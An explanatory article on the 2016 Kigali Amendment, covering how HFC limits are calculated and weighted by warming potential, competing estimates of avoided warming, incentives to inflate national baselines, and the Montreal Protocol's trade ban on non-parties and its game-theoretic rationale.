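# The 2016 Kigali Amendment: how an ozone treaty came to limit climate-warming refrigerants

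## What HFCs are and why an ozone treaty covers them

The Kigali Amendment is an international agreement to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), synthetic gases used mainly as refrigerants. Governments adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 as an addition to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, and 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified it. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat, many of them hundreds or thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The amendment gives each member a limit on HFCs that falls in steps over about two decades.

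The amendment brought HFCs, which warm the climate, under a treaty that governments had written to protect the ozone layer. People can't see the warming HFCs cause, and no equivalent of the Antarctic ozone hole could be traced to them. But by 2016 the treaty's institutions had nearly thirty years' experience in shrinking the market for refrigerants. A recurring question in the amendment's history is how far those institutions, rather than any visible harm, account for the agreement.

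### How a refrigerant cools and how it escapes

A refrigerator or air conditioner moves heat by circulating a refrigerant through a closed loop. The liquid refrigerant evaporates at low pressure in a coil inside the cabinet or room, drawing heat from the surrounding air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the air outside. The hot vapour gives up its heat in an outer coil and condenses back into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure and cools it, and then returns to the inner coil.

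Cooling equipment circulates the same gas repeatedly, but some leaks at joints and hoses, technicians let some out during repairs, and the rest escapes when someone scraps the appliance without draining it. Refrigerant made this year may therefore reach the air ten or twenty years from now. Cooling equipment and heat pumps accounted for 91 per cent of HFC emissions in 2020, according to a July draft of *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty. Insulating foams made up another 5.5 per cent, and most of the rest came from aerosols, solvents and fire extinguishers.

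Cooling equipment also warms the climate through the electricity it uses, wherever power stations burn fossil fuel. In many systems, this electricity use causes more warming over the equipment's lifetime than the escaping gas does. The amendment limits only the gas, which matters for some of the larger claims about the amendment's benefits.

### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

The first mass-market refrigerants of this chemical family were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Their extreme stability made them convenient for kitchen use but also allowed them to damage the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFC molecules last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists published measurements of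 abnormally low ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987.

As CFCs were phased out, manufacturers turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). The added hydrogen makes most of these molecules break down low in the atmosphere, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Because some still does, the parties also agreed to phase out HCFCs, by 2020 in developed countries and by 2030 in developing ones. Manufacturers then turned to HFCs, which contain no chlorine and could serve most of the same purposes.

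The Protocol had thus created much of the demand for the gases it would later restrict. In 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15 per cent a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this growth mainly to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs, and also to the rising number of cooling appliances.

### GWP and CO2-equivalent

HFCs differ greatly in how strongly they warm the climate, so the treaty weights each gas by its global warming potential (GWP) instead of counting tonnes alone. GWP is the warming that a kilogram of the gas causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Multiplying tonnes of gas by GWP gives tonnes of CO2-equivalent. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in cars and refrigerators, has a GWP of 1,430 in the treaty, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 1.43 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

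Because the limits are weighted by GWP, a country can meet its limit by using less gas or by switching to a gas with a lower GWP. For example, 1,000 tonnes of a refrigerant with a GWP of 143 would count for a tenth as much as 1,000 tonnes of one with a GWP of 1,430. The treaty's GWPs come from the 2007 fourth assessment report of the UN's climate science panel, according to an industry web page titled *Kigali Amendment*. Later reports have revised the values, but a fixed list keeps a country's limit and its yearly consumption on the same scale.

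Many HFCs last only ten to twenty years in the air, while part of any release of carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Cutting HFCs therefore slows warming within decades. A tonne of CO2-equivalent in HFCs also causes more of its warming early than a tonne of carbon dioxide does, a difference that a 100-year average does not show.

CFCs have even higher GWPs, very roughly 4,700 to 10,700, so replacing a kilogram of CFC with a kilogram of HFC-134a clearly helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. The worry about HFCs was how much warming they would cause as their use grew, with billions of people in hot countries buying their first air conditioner.

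### How the Protocol works

The amendment builds on two treaties. The parties to the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework treaty, promised to cooperate in protecting the ozone layer but accepted no numerical limits. The Montreal Protocol set those limits. It lists "controlled substances" in its annexes, with a timetable for each group that limits production and "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can calculate consumption from factory and customs records, without measuring leaks from individual refrigerators.

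Developing countries have later deadlines and can draw on a fund that richer members pay into. Under Article 5 of the Protocol, a developing country qualifies if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled ozone-depleting substances per person per year when the Protocol took effect for it. Treaty documents call these countries Article 5 parties and all others non-Article 5 parties. The Article 5 group includes countries that are now wealthy, such as Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

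The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its rules by adjustment or by amendment. An *adjustment* changes the timetable for a substance that is already listed. The parties adopt it at one of their meetings, and it binds all of them without ratification. They used an adjustment in 2007 to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs. An *amendment* is needed to add a new kind of substance, and it binds only the states that ratify it. HFCs were not yet listed in 2016, so adding them required an amendment. Now that they are listed, the parties can speed up the HFC timetable by adjustment, which would bind every state that has ratified Kigali.

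The Montreal Protocol has expanded since 1987, when it required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Repeated adjustments turned such cuts into phase-outs, and four amendments before Kigali added more chemicals, all of them harmful to ozone.

### The case for including a gas that leaves ozone alone

HFCs did not fit that pattern. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the legal basis for covering them is in the Vienna Convention, which obliges its parties to protect human health and the environment against adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

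The legal case for covering HFCs is weak on a narrow reading, because the Vienna Convention addresses harm from damage to the ozone layer, which HFCs do not cause. The stronger argument is that the parties were responsible for the spread of HFCs. The gases came into mass use because the parties had restricted their predecessors, so the extra warming was a side effect of protecting ozone, and the body that had caused it was well placed to deal with it. Legal experts at the UN climate convention, whose Kyoto Protocol already covered HFC emissions, objected that the gases fell under their treaty. Supporters of the amendment answered that the Montreal Protocol would limit production and leave emissions to the climate treaty. The amendment procedure also made the legal doubt much less important, because a state that found the reading too broad could decline to ratify.

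The practical case was easier to make. Substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, though not for all, and the Ozone Secretariat considers limits on production and consumption better suited to such gases than the climate convention's approach of controlling emissions. HFCs come from a limited number of chemical plants and cross borders in cylinders and finished appliances, but they leak from far too many machines to inspect. The Protocol was also already working with importers and appliance makers to move them off HCFCs, and many of them were about to buy HFC equipment instead. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes the parties as now finishing the phase-out of HCFCs while they phase down HFCs.

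### How much warming the amendment avoids

Public accounts of the amendment give figures for its benefit ranging from 0.1°C to 1°C of avoided warming. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that, without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have nearly tripled, from 1.45 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 Gt in 2050. The 2050 figure equals almost 8 per cent of worldwide emissions in 2025. The agreed schedule should prevent a total of more than 80 Gt of emissions by 2050, avoiding 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

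These numbers are hard to reconcile. If emissions rose in a straight line from 1.45 to 4.26 Gt a year, they would total about 86 Gt over the thirty years. To prevent 80 Gt of that, the world would have had to stop emitting HFCs almost immediately in 2020. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, a report by the Protocol's own scientific panel, instead projects that emissions under the amendment will peak before about 2035 and fall to just under 1 Gt a year by 2050. The 80 Gt figure most likely comes from an older projection with faster early growth.

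The starting points differ too. According to the industry page *Kigali Amendment*, which reports the assessment's findings, emissions in 2020 were similar to that 2050 level of just under 1 Gt. This figure excludes HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas produced as waste when the refrigerant HCFC-22 is made. Adding HFC-23 emissions, estimated from air measurements at about 0.25 Gt in 2019, closes only part of the gap to the Secretariat's 1.45 Gt. The totals are best treated as rough estimates.

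The 2022 assessment is the firmest source on temperature. It projects that HFCs, again excluding HFC-23, would warm the surface by 0.3–0.5°C in 2100 if nobody controlled them, and by 0.04°C under the amendment. The benefit is the difference between these projections, not a forecast that temperatures will fall. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) also explains the figure as a gap between two projected futures. The comparison overstates the treaty's effect because it assumes no national laws on HFCs either. Some governments had such laws before 2016, so part of the warming would have been avoided without Kigali.

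The popular figure of "up to 0.5°C" is the top of that range. In 2013 Yangyang Xu and colleagues calculated that phasing down HFCs could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100 if their use grew fast, and up to 0.35°C if it grew slowly. The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), a Washington advocacy group that had brought the researchers together, made the higher number a slogan of its campaign for the amendment and still uses it. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) equates the half degree with 420 Gt of avoided emissions, more than ten years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and attributes most of it to the schedule agreed in Kigali.

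IGSD estimates the benefit by 2050 at 0.1°C, in line with the Secretariat. About four-fifths of the promised half degree would therefore come after 2050, and that share depends on assumptions about how many air conditioners people would have been running in the 2080s and which gas the machines would have used.

In one of its two unrelated uses, "up to 1°C" refers to the combined effect of the amendment and more efficient cooling. After the parties' meeting of November 2026 in Kigali, the Ozone Secretariat reported its head as saying that the two together could avoid up to one degree of warming by the end of the century. This figure appears to be double the top of the range estimated for the amendment alone. The UN Environment Programme and the International Energy Agency estimate that better efficiency could roughly double the climate benefit, and the 2022 assessment also finds the two effects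 to be of the same order of magnitude. But according to the assessment, the gain from efficiency depends heavily on how dirty the electricity is and how fast power stations stop burning fossil fuel. On a clean grid, an efficient air conditioner saves money but hardly any carbon. The amendment also does not require anyone to improve efficiency. The benefit would reach a full degree only if HFC use would otherwise have grown fast, electricity is cleaned up slowly, and countries separately adopt appliance standards.

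The other "up to 1°C" comes from IISD, the research institute that publishes the Bulletin. It refers to the warming that the Protocol's original measures against CFCs and similar gases will avert by 2050. IISD counts the 0.3–0.5°C from Kigali's limits on HFCs in addition to this.

| Warming avoided | By | What avoids it | Compared with | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 2050 | HFC phase-down | HFC growth without the amendment | Ozone Secretariat, IGSD |
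| 0.3–0.5°C | 2100 | HFC controls | No HFC controls of any kind; HFC-23 left out | 2022 assessment |
| Up to 0.5°C | 2100 | HFC phase-down | The same, with fast growth in HFC use | Ozone Secretariat, IGSD |
| Up to 1°C | 2100 | HFC phase-down plus efficient cooling | Fast HFC growth and no efficiency gains | Ozone Secretariat |
| Up to 1°C | 2050 | The Protocol's original measures | No limits on CFCs and similar gases | IISD |

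For the amendment alone, the figure to use is 0.3–0.5°C of avoided warming by 2100, and the lower half of that range is at least as plausible as the upper. The figure may change soon, because the next full ozone assessment will include new data on HFC trends. It is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a page from NOAA, the US agency whose scientists help write the assessments. If estimates of how fast HFC use would otherwise have grown were revised, every row of the table except the last would change.

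## How each country's HFC limit is calculated

The warming the amendment avoids depends on how much HFC each country may still produce and consume a year. Every member calculates its limit with a formula in Article 2J, which the amendment added to the Protocol. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* contains the wording.

Each year, a government adds up the country's consumption of all HFCs (production plus imports minus exports), weighting each gas by the global warming potential (GWP) listed for it in the treaty. The total must not exceed a set percentage of the country's baseline, and the percentage falls in steps. Countries that make HFCs also have a production limit, set at the same percentages of a baseline of past production.

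The baseline is a country's average yearly HFC consumption over three baseline years plus a share of its HCFC baseline, converted into CO2-equivalent. The HCFC baseline is the level from which the country was already measuring its HCFC cuts. For developing countries, it is average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010, and for developed countries it dates from 1989. The HCFC share allows for users who still depended on HCFCs and would probably need HFCs next. Developed countries had largely finished switching from HCFCs by 2011–2013, so they add a smaller share.

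The limits in this table are percentages of the baseline.

| | Most non-Article 5 parties | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
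| Second limit | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Third limit | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Fourth limit | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted alongside the amendment, lists the members of the two smaller groups. Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mostly hot countries that had insisted on more time. All other developing countries, including China, are in Group 1. Group 2's limit falls in steps of ten percentage points until 2042, then drops from 70 to 15 per cent in 2047, the largest step in any of the schedules.

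The US baseline is 302.5 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2-equivalent a year, according to Shaw and Gunning's *Phase Down the Production and Consumption of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a goal statement from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The limit that began in 2024 is 60 per cent of that baseline, or 181.5 Mt a year.

### Two countries with the same past use

Suppose a developed country and a Group 1 country each consumed an average of 10 Mt CO2-equivalent of HFCs in their baseline years, and each has an HCFC baseline of 8 Mt CO2-equivalent. The developed country adds 15 per cent of its HCFC baseline to its HFC average, which gives an HFC baseline of 11.2 Mt. The Group 1 country adds 65 per cent, which gives 15.2 Mt.

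| From | Developed country's limit (Mt) | Group 1 country's limit (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.08 | none |
| 2024 | 6.72 | 15.20 |
| 2029 | 3.36 | 13.68 |
| 2034 | 2.24 | 13.68 |
| 2035 | 2.24 | 10.64 |
| 2036 | 1.68 | 10.64 |
| 2040 | 1.68 | 7.60 |
| 2045 | 1.68 | 3.04 |

Group 1's 2024 limit is usually called a "freeze", but in this example it is 52 per cent above the country's average use and does not fall below that average until 2040. The developed country's first "10 per cent cut" also left its limit slightly above its past use, so the real reduction began in 2024. Measured against past use, the final cuts are 83 per cent for the developed country and 70 per cent for the Group 1 country, smaller than the 85 and 80 per cent in the schedules.

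A developing country's HFC baseline includes 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline, which raises its limit. Some summaries of the amendment wrongly present the 65 per cent as a cut that developing countries must make. The size of the increase varies from country to country. If a country's HCFC baseline were three times its average HFC use, its HFC use would be frozen at almost three times that average.

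### One basket for all HFCs

Article 2J sets a single limit for all eighteen listed HFCs together and bans none of them. A country can keep using a strongly warming gas where it has no good substitute and make its cuts elsewhere. In the companion decision, the parties let developing countries choose which HFCs and which industries to tackle first.

Many air conditioners use R-410A, a blend of equal weights of HFC-32 and HFC-125. The treaty assigns these gases GWPs of 675 and 3,500, so the blend's GWP is about 2,088. A newer refrigerant, R-32, is pure HFC-32. A kilogram of R-32 counts for about 68 per cent less than a kilogram of R-410A, so the same allowance covers about three times as much gas.

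If the Group 1 country above had used only R-410A, switching entirely to R-32 at the same tonnage would cut its consumption to 3.23 Mt, just 6 per cent above its 2045 limit. The developed country would still have to cut that amount by nearly half to reach 1.68 Mt. This assumes that the market does not grow and that no HCFC equipment needs replacing, which is unrealistic for most developing countries. Growing markets will also need refrigerants that do not count towards the limit because they are not on the treaty's list, such as propane, carbon dioxide and HFOs, a newer family of fluorinated gases.

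The amount of HFC that the HCFC part of the baseline allows also depends on which gas a country chooses. HCFC-22, the main HCFC in air conditioners, has a GWP of 1,810 in the treaty. Each kilogram of it in a developing country's HCFC baseline therefore adds room for 0.56 kilograms of R-410A or 1.74 kilograms of R-32. This leaves room for growth if the country replaces HCFC-22 directly with R-32, but is tight if it switches to R-410A.

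The basket cannot be the only reason for the move to R-32, which began before developing countries had any HFC limits. In 2019 China's exports of R-32 rose and its exports of HFC-125 fell sharply, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). The trade magazine took this as a sign that air conditioner production was shifting from R-410A to R-32.

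Governments do not have to pass the basket's flexibility on to companies. The draft plan for China's 2024 quotas, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, gave producers a separate quota for each gas. A producer could ask to swap quota between gases only if its total CO2-equivalent did not rise and its quota for any one gas grew by no more than 10 per cent. SunSirs, a Chinese commodity-data company, puts that ceiling at 30 per cent in 2026. The ministry defended separate quotas in an explanatory note to the draft, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, arguing that sudden changes in what producers made could cause large price swings.

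### The incentive to raise the baseline

When the parties settled the formula in October 2016, the developed countries' baseline years were already over. Group 1's were about four to six years away, and Group 2's about eight to ten. Developing countries could therefore raise their future limits by producing or importing more during their baseline years.

One extra tonne of CO2-equivalent consumed in a single baseline year raises the three-year average by a third of a tonne, which also raises every later limit. For a Group 1 country, this adds about 5.5 tonnes to its total allowance through the end of 2044. The gas counts even if nobody uses it, because consumption as the treaty defines it includes gas stored in warehouses.

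NRDC's *New Study Shows Pathway to Phasing Down HFCs in India* points out that countries with a century of air conditioning start from a high baseline, while India's market is small compared with its need to grow. Using past years as the baseline would have locked in that difference.

In 2019 Chinese producers added yearly capacity for 80,000 tonnes of R-32, 60,000 tonnes of HFC-125 and 30,000 tonnes of HFC-134a. China Chemical Reporter wrote that some companies had hurried to finish plants before the baseline years so they could compete for larger quotas. They had already seen refrigerant prices rise when the government introduced quotas for HCFCs.

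Under China's draft plan, each company's 2024 quota for most gases equalled its average output of that gas in 2020–2022, so companies that had produced more received larger quotas. In its explanatory note, China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment acknowledged that producers had kept HFC supplies ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. The ministry held back part of the allowance that came from the 65 per cent addition to avoid adding to the oversupply.

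The ministry's statement is the strongest evidence that the incentive worked, because the ministry had organised checks of every producer's output. But it did not estimate how much of the output was surplus, and demand for cooling was also growing. The statement is also more direct evidence about production than about consumption, because some of the extra gas may have been exported.

The draft put China's baselines at 1.852 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent for production and 904 million tonnes for consumption. The ministry's final plan of November 2023 capped production at 1.853 billion tonnes, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Quota Allocation Plan for HFC in 2024 released*. The limits leave room for production to grow, even when measured in tonnes of gas rather than CO2-equivalent. CHEAA, a Chinese appliance-industry website, reports that total HFC production quotas for 2026 rose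 by 5,963 tonnes to 797,845.

The campaign group EIA objects to this room for growth. China consumed 769.4 Mt in 2023, or 85 per cent of its baseline, according to EIA UK's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. Consumption could therefore rise by about 17 per cent before reaching the limit. The 2029 limit is still about 45 Mt above the 2023 level, and the limit does not fall below that level until 2035, when it drops to about 633 Mt. The HCFC addition would have created some room even without surplus production, so the gap does not measure how far producers inflated the baseline.

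To restrain the build-up, the Chinese government also stopped approving new capacity for five HFCs from 1 January 2022, two years before the treaty's freeze, as Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reported. Those five gases made up more than three-quarters of the country's HFC production. But plants that already had environmental approval could still expand, and existing plants could run closer to full capacity. The restriction also began after two of the three baseline years had passed.

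HFC production and consumption in developing countries as a whole peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, and fell in 2023. The Ozone Secretariat calls this a significant achievement because it came well before any required cut. Production may also have fallen because producers had no reason to make extra gas once it could no longer raise their countries' baselines. Totals for the whole group are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributed.

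A generous baseline delays the cuts and makes each one smaller, but does not cancel them. Ziqi Wu and colleagues modelled China's compliance and found that it would prevent emissions of 18.9 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent by 2060, compared with a future without new policies. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *China* summarises their study.

There is less evidence that Group 2 countries have tried to inflate their baselines. Their baseline years run to the end of 2026, so the Secretariat can't begin to establish the baselines until governments report that year's data in 2027. India's refrigerant production was expected to grow from 24,300 tonnes in 2018 to about 75,000 tonnes in 2028, according to estimates in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *India*. An increase in air conditioners could explain such growth even if no one tried to inflate the baseline.

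India's rules give companies a reason to add HFC capacity before 2028. In April 2026 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change told the authorities that approve new plants to allow no additional HFC capacity for controlled uses after 31 December 2027. Under its memorandum, *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026), later production rules will take account of the capacity operating on 1 January 2028. A plant that opens in 2027 is too late to raise the national baseline, but it could give its owner a larger share of what India may produce.

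### The high-temperature exemption and the technical reviews

Some substitutes for HFCs work less well in extreme heat, so the parties added an exemption for hot countries. A country qualifies if, over ten consecutive years, it averaged at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. The companion decision lists 34 eligible countries, including all nine Group 2 countries other than India.

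The exemption applies only where no suitable alternative exists, and only to three kinds of equipment: multi-split air conditioners, split ducted air conditioners and ducted commercial packaged units. An eligible country had to notify the Secretariat at least a year before its freeze date. The exemption initially lasts four years, and the country must give notice again every four years to extend it. The country reports the exempt gas separately and cannot get money from the Protocol's fund to replace that gas while the exemption lasts.

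The parties also recognized that these countries might need HCFC-22 for longer. If a country using the exemption exceeds its HCFC limit in 2025 or 2026 because of HCFC-22 in the same three kinds of equipment, it can ask the parties to postpone judging whether it has complied. It must still keep to the HCFC schedule for all other uses.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the Protocol's expert body on substitutes and their costs, advises the parties on whether to extend the exemption. It also reviews alternatives to HFCs more generally every five years, starting in 2022. The parties will consider procedures for other exemptions, such as those for essential uses, in 2029.

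The parties asked the panel to conduct another review four or five years before 2028, to consider delaying Group 2's freeze by two years if the relevant industries had grown beyond a certain threshold. India's environment ministry still used the original freeze date of 1 January 2028 in its April 2026 memorandum.

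## The ban on trade with states outside the agreement

A government that stays outside the amendment escapes these limits, while its people still benefit from the cuts other countries make. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol makes staying outside more expensive by forbidding members to trade controlled substances with non-members. Many accounts treat this ban as a major reason for the Protocol's universal membership. For HFCs, the ban takes effect only on 1 January 2033.

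### What Article 4 banned

The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs and halons, a group of fire-extinguishing gases, from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect. The Protocol took effect at the start of 1989, so those imports had to end by the start of 1990.

The rules on exports were looser. From 1993, developing-country members could not export to non-members. Developed countries still could, but Article 3 of the treaty (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989) no longer let them subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. A tonne sold to a non-member therefore counted as much toward the exporter's limit as a tonne sold at home.

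In 1990 the parties extended the export ban to all members, and later amendments added more gases. The table gives the main dates from the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, together with Kigali's start date.

| Gases | Import ban | Export ban | Ban on products containing the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons in the original Protocol | 1990 | 1993 | Yes, for listed products |
| HCFCs | 2004 | 2004 | No |
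| HFCs | 2033 | 2033 | No |

The product list for CFCs and halons included refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols. The 1987 text also required the parties to study a wider ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs, and the parties never drew up a list of such goods.

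The import ban and the product list mainly addressed the risk that production would move to non-member countries. Without them, a CFC maker facing limits at home could have built a plant in a non-member country and sold refrigerators filled with the gas back to its old customers. Imports of the gas itself already counted towards a member's consumption limit, but gas inside a finished appliance did not, and the product list closed that gap. Members also had to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making the gases, and could offer no new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting the plants.

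The export ban was meant mainly to discourage free riding. Most developing countries made no CFCs and bought them from companies in richer countries. A government outside the agreement escaped the limits, but its refrigerator factories and repair shops risked running short of CFCs once members stopped selling to them. Negotiators later disagreed about which of the two aims had mattered more.

Under Article 4, a state that belongs to the Protocol but has not accepted the limits on a particular gas counts as an outsider for that gas. In a briefing paper from about 1993, a government office called the Global Atmosphere Division warned that states that failed to ratify the London Amendment of 1990 would count as outsiders in this way. Members would stop trading with them in the gases that amendment had added, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane.

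### How the ban fits world trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of the World Trade Organization's rules, generally forbids governments to ban imports or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to do both. GATT's Article XX allows exceptions for measures needed to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and for measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the government also restricts its own producers or consumers. A government may not use these exceptions to discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. During the 1987 negotiations, a lawyer from the GATT secretariat advised that the exceptions could cover the ban.

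Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, the parties may permit trade with a non-member if they find that it fully complies with the limits and the trade ban, and if it has submitted data to prove it. The ban therefore depends on how a state behaves as well as on whether it has joined. This makes discrimination against non-members easier to justify, but it also weakens the pressure to ratify, because a state that makes the cuts without joining can ask to keep its trade.

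No government has challenged Article 4 in a trade dispute, so no tribunal has ruled on it. For some years, there were also no non-members left to bring a challenge. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that the rules on non-members lost relevance after every state had ratified the Protocol in 2009 and its first four amendments in 2014. The Kigali Amendment made the rules relevant again because they apply to trade with states that have not ratified it.

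The law on similar measures for climate policy remains unsettled. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) called the WTO's position ambiguous, but judged from past rulings that it would look more favourably on a measure agreed by many governments than on one imposed by a single government. Many governments agreed to Article 4, which should help its defence if a state outside the agreement ever brings a case over HFCs.

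### How a trade ban creates a threshold

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argued that an environmental treaty succeeds only if it changes what states gain by joining. In his account, protecting the ozone layer would normally be a free-rider problem, in which each state does best by leaving others to act. A trade ban makes joining worthwhile, but only once enough other states have joined.

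Suppose there are 101 identical states. Cutting its use of a harmful gas costs a state 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all 101 cut, each ends up with 101 − 10 = 91. But whatever the others do, a state is better off by 9 if it doesn't cut, because it avoids the cost of 10 and loses only 1 in benefit. With no other incentive, all 101 refuse and end up with zero.

Now suppose the agreement also bans trade in certain goods between members and outsiders. Losing all trade in those goods would cost a state 20, or 0.2 for each of its 100 trading partners. One state is still deciding whether to join, and *k* of the other 100 have already joined.

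- If it stays out, it loses trade with the *k* members, which costs 20*k*/100.
- If it joins, it loses trade with the 100 − *k* outsiders, which costs 20(100 − *k*)/100.

Joining therefore saves the state trade worth 20(2*k* − 100)/100. This exceeds 9, the net cost of cutting, when *k* is greater than 72.5, so the state gains by joining once *k* reaches 73.

| Other states inside (*k*) | Result of staying out | Result of joining | Gain from joining |
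|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −29 | −29 |
| 50 | 40 | 31 | −9 |
| 72 | 57.6 | 57.4 | −0.2 |
| 73 | 58.4 | 58.6 | +0.2 |
| 100 | 80 | 91 | +11 |

The only stable outcomes are that no state joins or that every state does. The first state to join would lose 29, and a state that left once everyone had joined would lose 11. An agreement with 60 members would collapse, because each member would do better by leaving. With 80 members, every outsider would want to join.

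The threat also becomes more credible as the number of outsiders falls. With 50 outsiders, each member loses 10 from the ban, as much as from making the cuts, and would be tempted not to enforce it. With one outsider, each member loses 0.2, while the outsider loses 20. Once every state has joined, members lose nothing from the ban.

The threshold depends on how much each side loses when trade stops. If members lost nothing by cutting off trade, a state would gain by joining from *k* = 46. If both sides lose equally, as in the table, the threshold is always more than half of the other states. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will therefore stay out, even though all states would be better off if they all joined. If the loss from having no trade were less than 9, a state would never gain by joining, however many others were members.

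Real states differ, and in the 1980s a few of them made and used most of the world's CFCs, so the threshold in practice was probably closer to a share of the market than to a number of states. The Protocol's entry into force likewise required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg credit this minimum with getting states over the threshold, because no state had to make cuts or give up trade until enough others had joined.

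### Testing the threshold in a laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people could cross such a threshold. They recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in fixed groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, every player handed in either a red card, which stood for cutting emissions, or a black card, which stood for not cutting them. A black card earned the player 3 tokens, while a red card gave 2 tokens to everyone else in the group. The instructions did not mention trade or the environment.

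After five rounds, the groups began voting on whether to play a linked version of the game, in which players who chose different colours lost the benefits of trading with each other. Choosing red left a player better off if at least three of the other four players also chose it in the high-trade version, but only if all four did in the low-trade version. The two main voting rules resembled two ways of starting a trade ban. Under the "unilateral" rule, one vote imposed the linked game on the whole group, and everyone could still play either card. Under the "multilateral" rule, the linked game needed three or four votes, depending on the version, and those who had voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds.

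| Version | Voting rule | Groups that tried the linked game (of 20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trade | Unilateral | 19 | 15 coordinated very well, 4 failed |
| High trade | Multilateral | 19 | Almost all coordinated very well |
| Low trade | Unilateral | 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Low trade | Multilateral | About 15 | All of these succeeded |

The high success rate under the multilateral rule partly follows from the design, because the rule obliged enough players to cooperate. The more informative result is that groups relying on the threat of a weak trade penalty often failed when nothing bound the players who had voted for it. In the low-trade version, a player who chose black while the other four chose red lost only one token, earning 13 instead of 14.

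The experiment supports Barrett's reading of the Protocol, that the ban worked together with the minimum number of members. It can't show how large the trade penalty was for real governments, because the researchers chose the payoffs. The journal version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), reaches the same theoretical conclusion, that linking trade to a shared benefit is at best a coordination problem when each player decides alone. Barrett still recommends the approach for climate policy. According to his author page on the commentary site Project Syndicate, he and several co-authors called in January 2024 for narrow, binding agreements modelled on the Montreal Protocol.

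### What ratification records show

If Barrett is right, each ratification should have made the next one more likely. A 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner found that early ratifications of the Protocol did lead other states to ratify, and Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to the trade restriction. But governments may also follow their neighbours for other reasons, such as shared scientific advice or diplomatic pressure, and it is hard to distinguish these from fear of losing trade using ratification dates alone.

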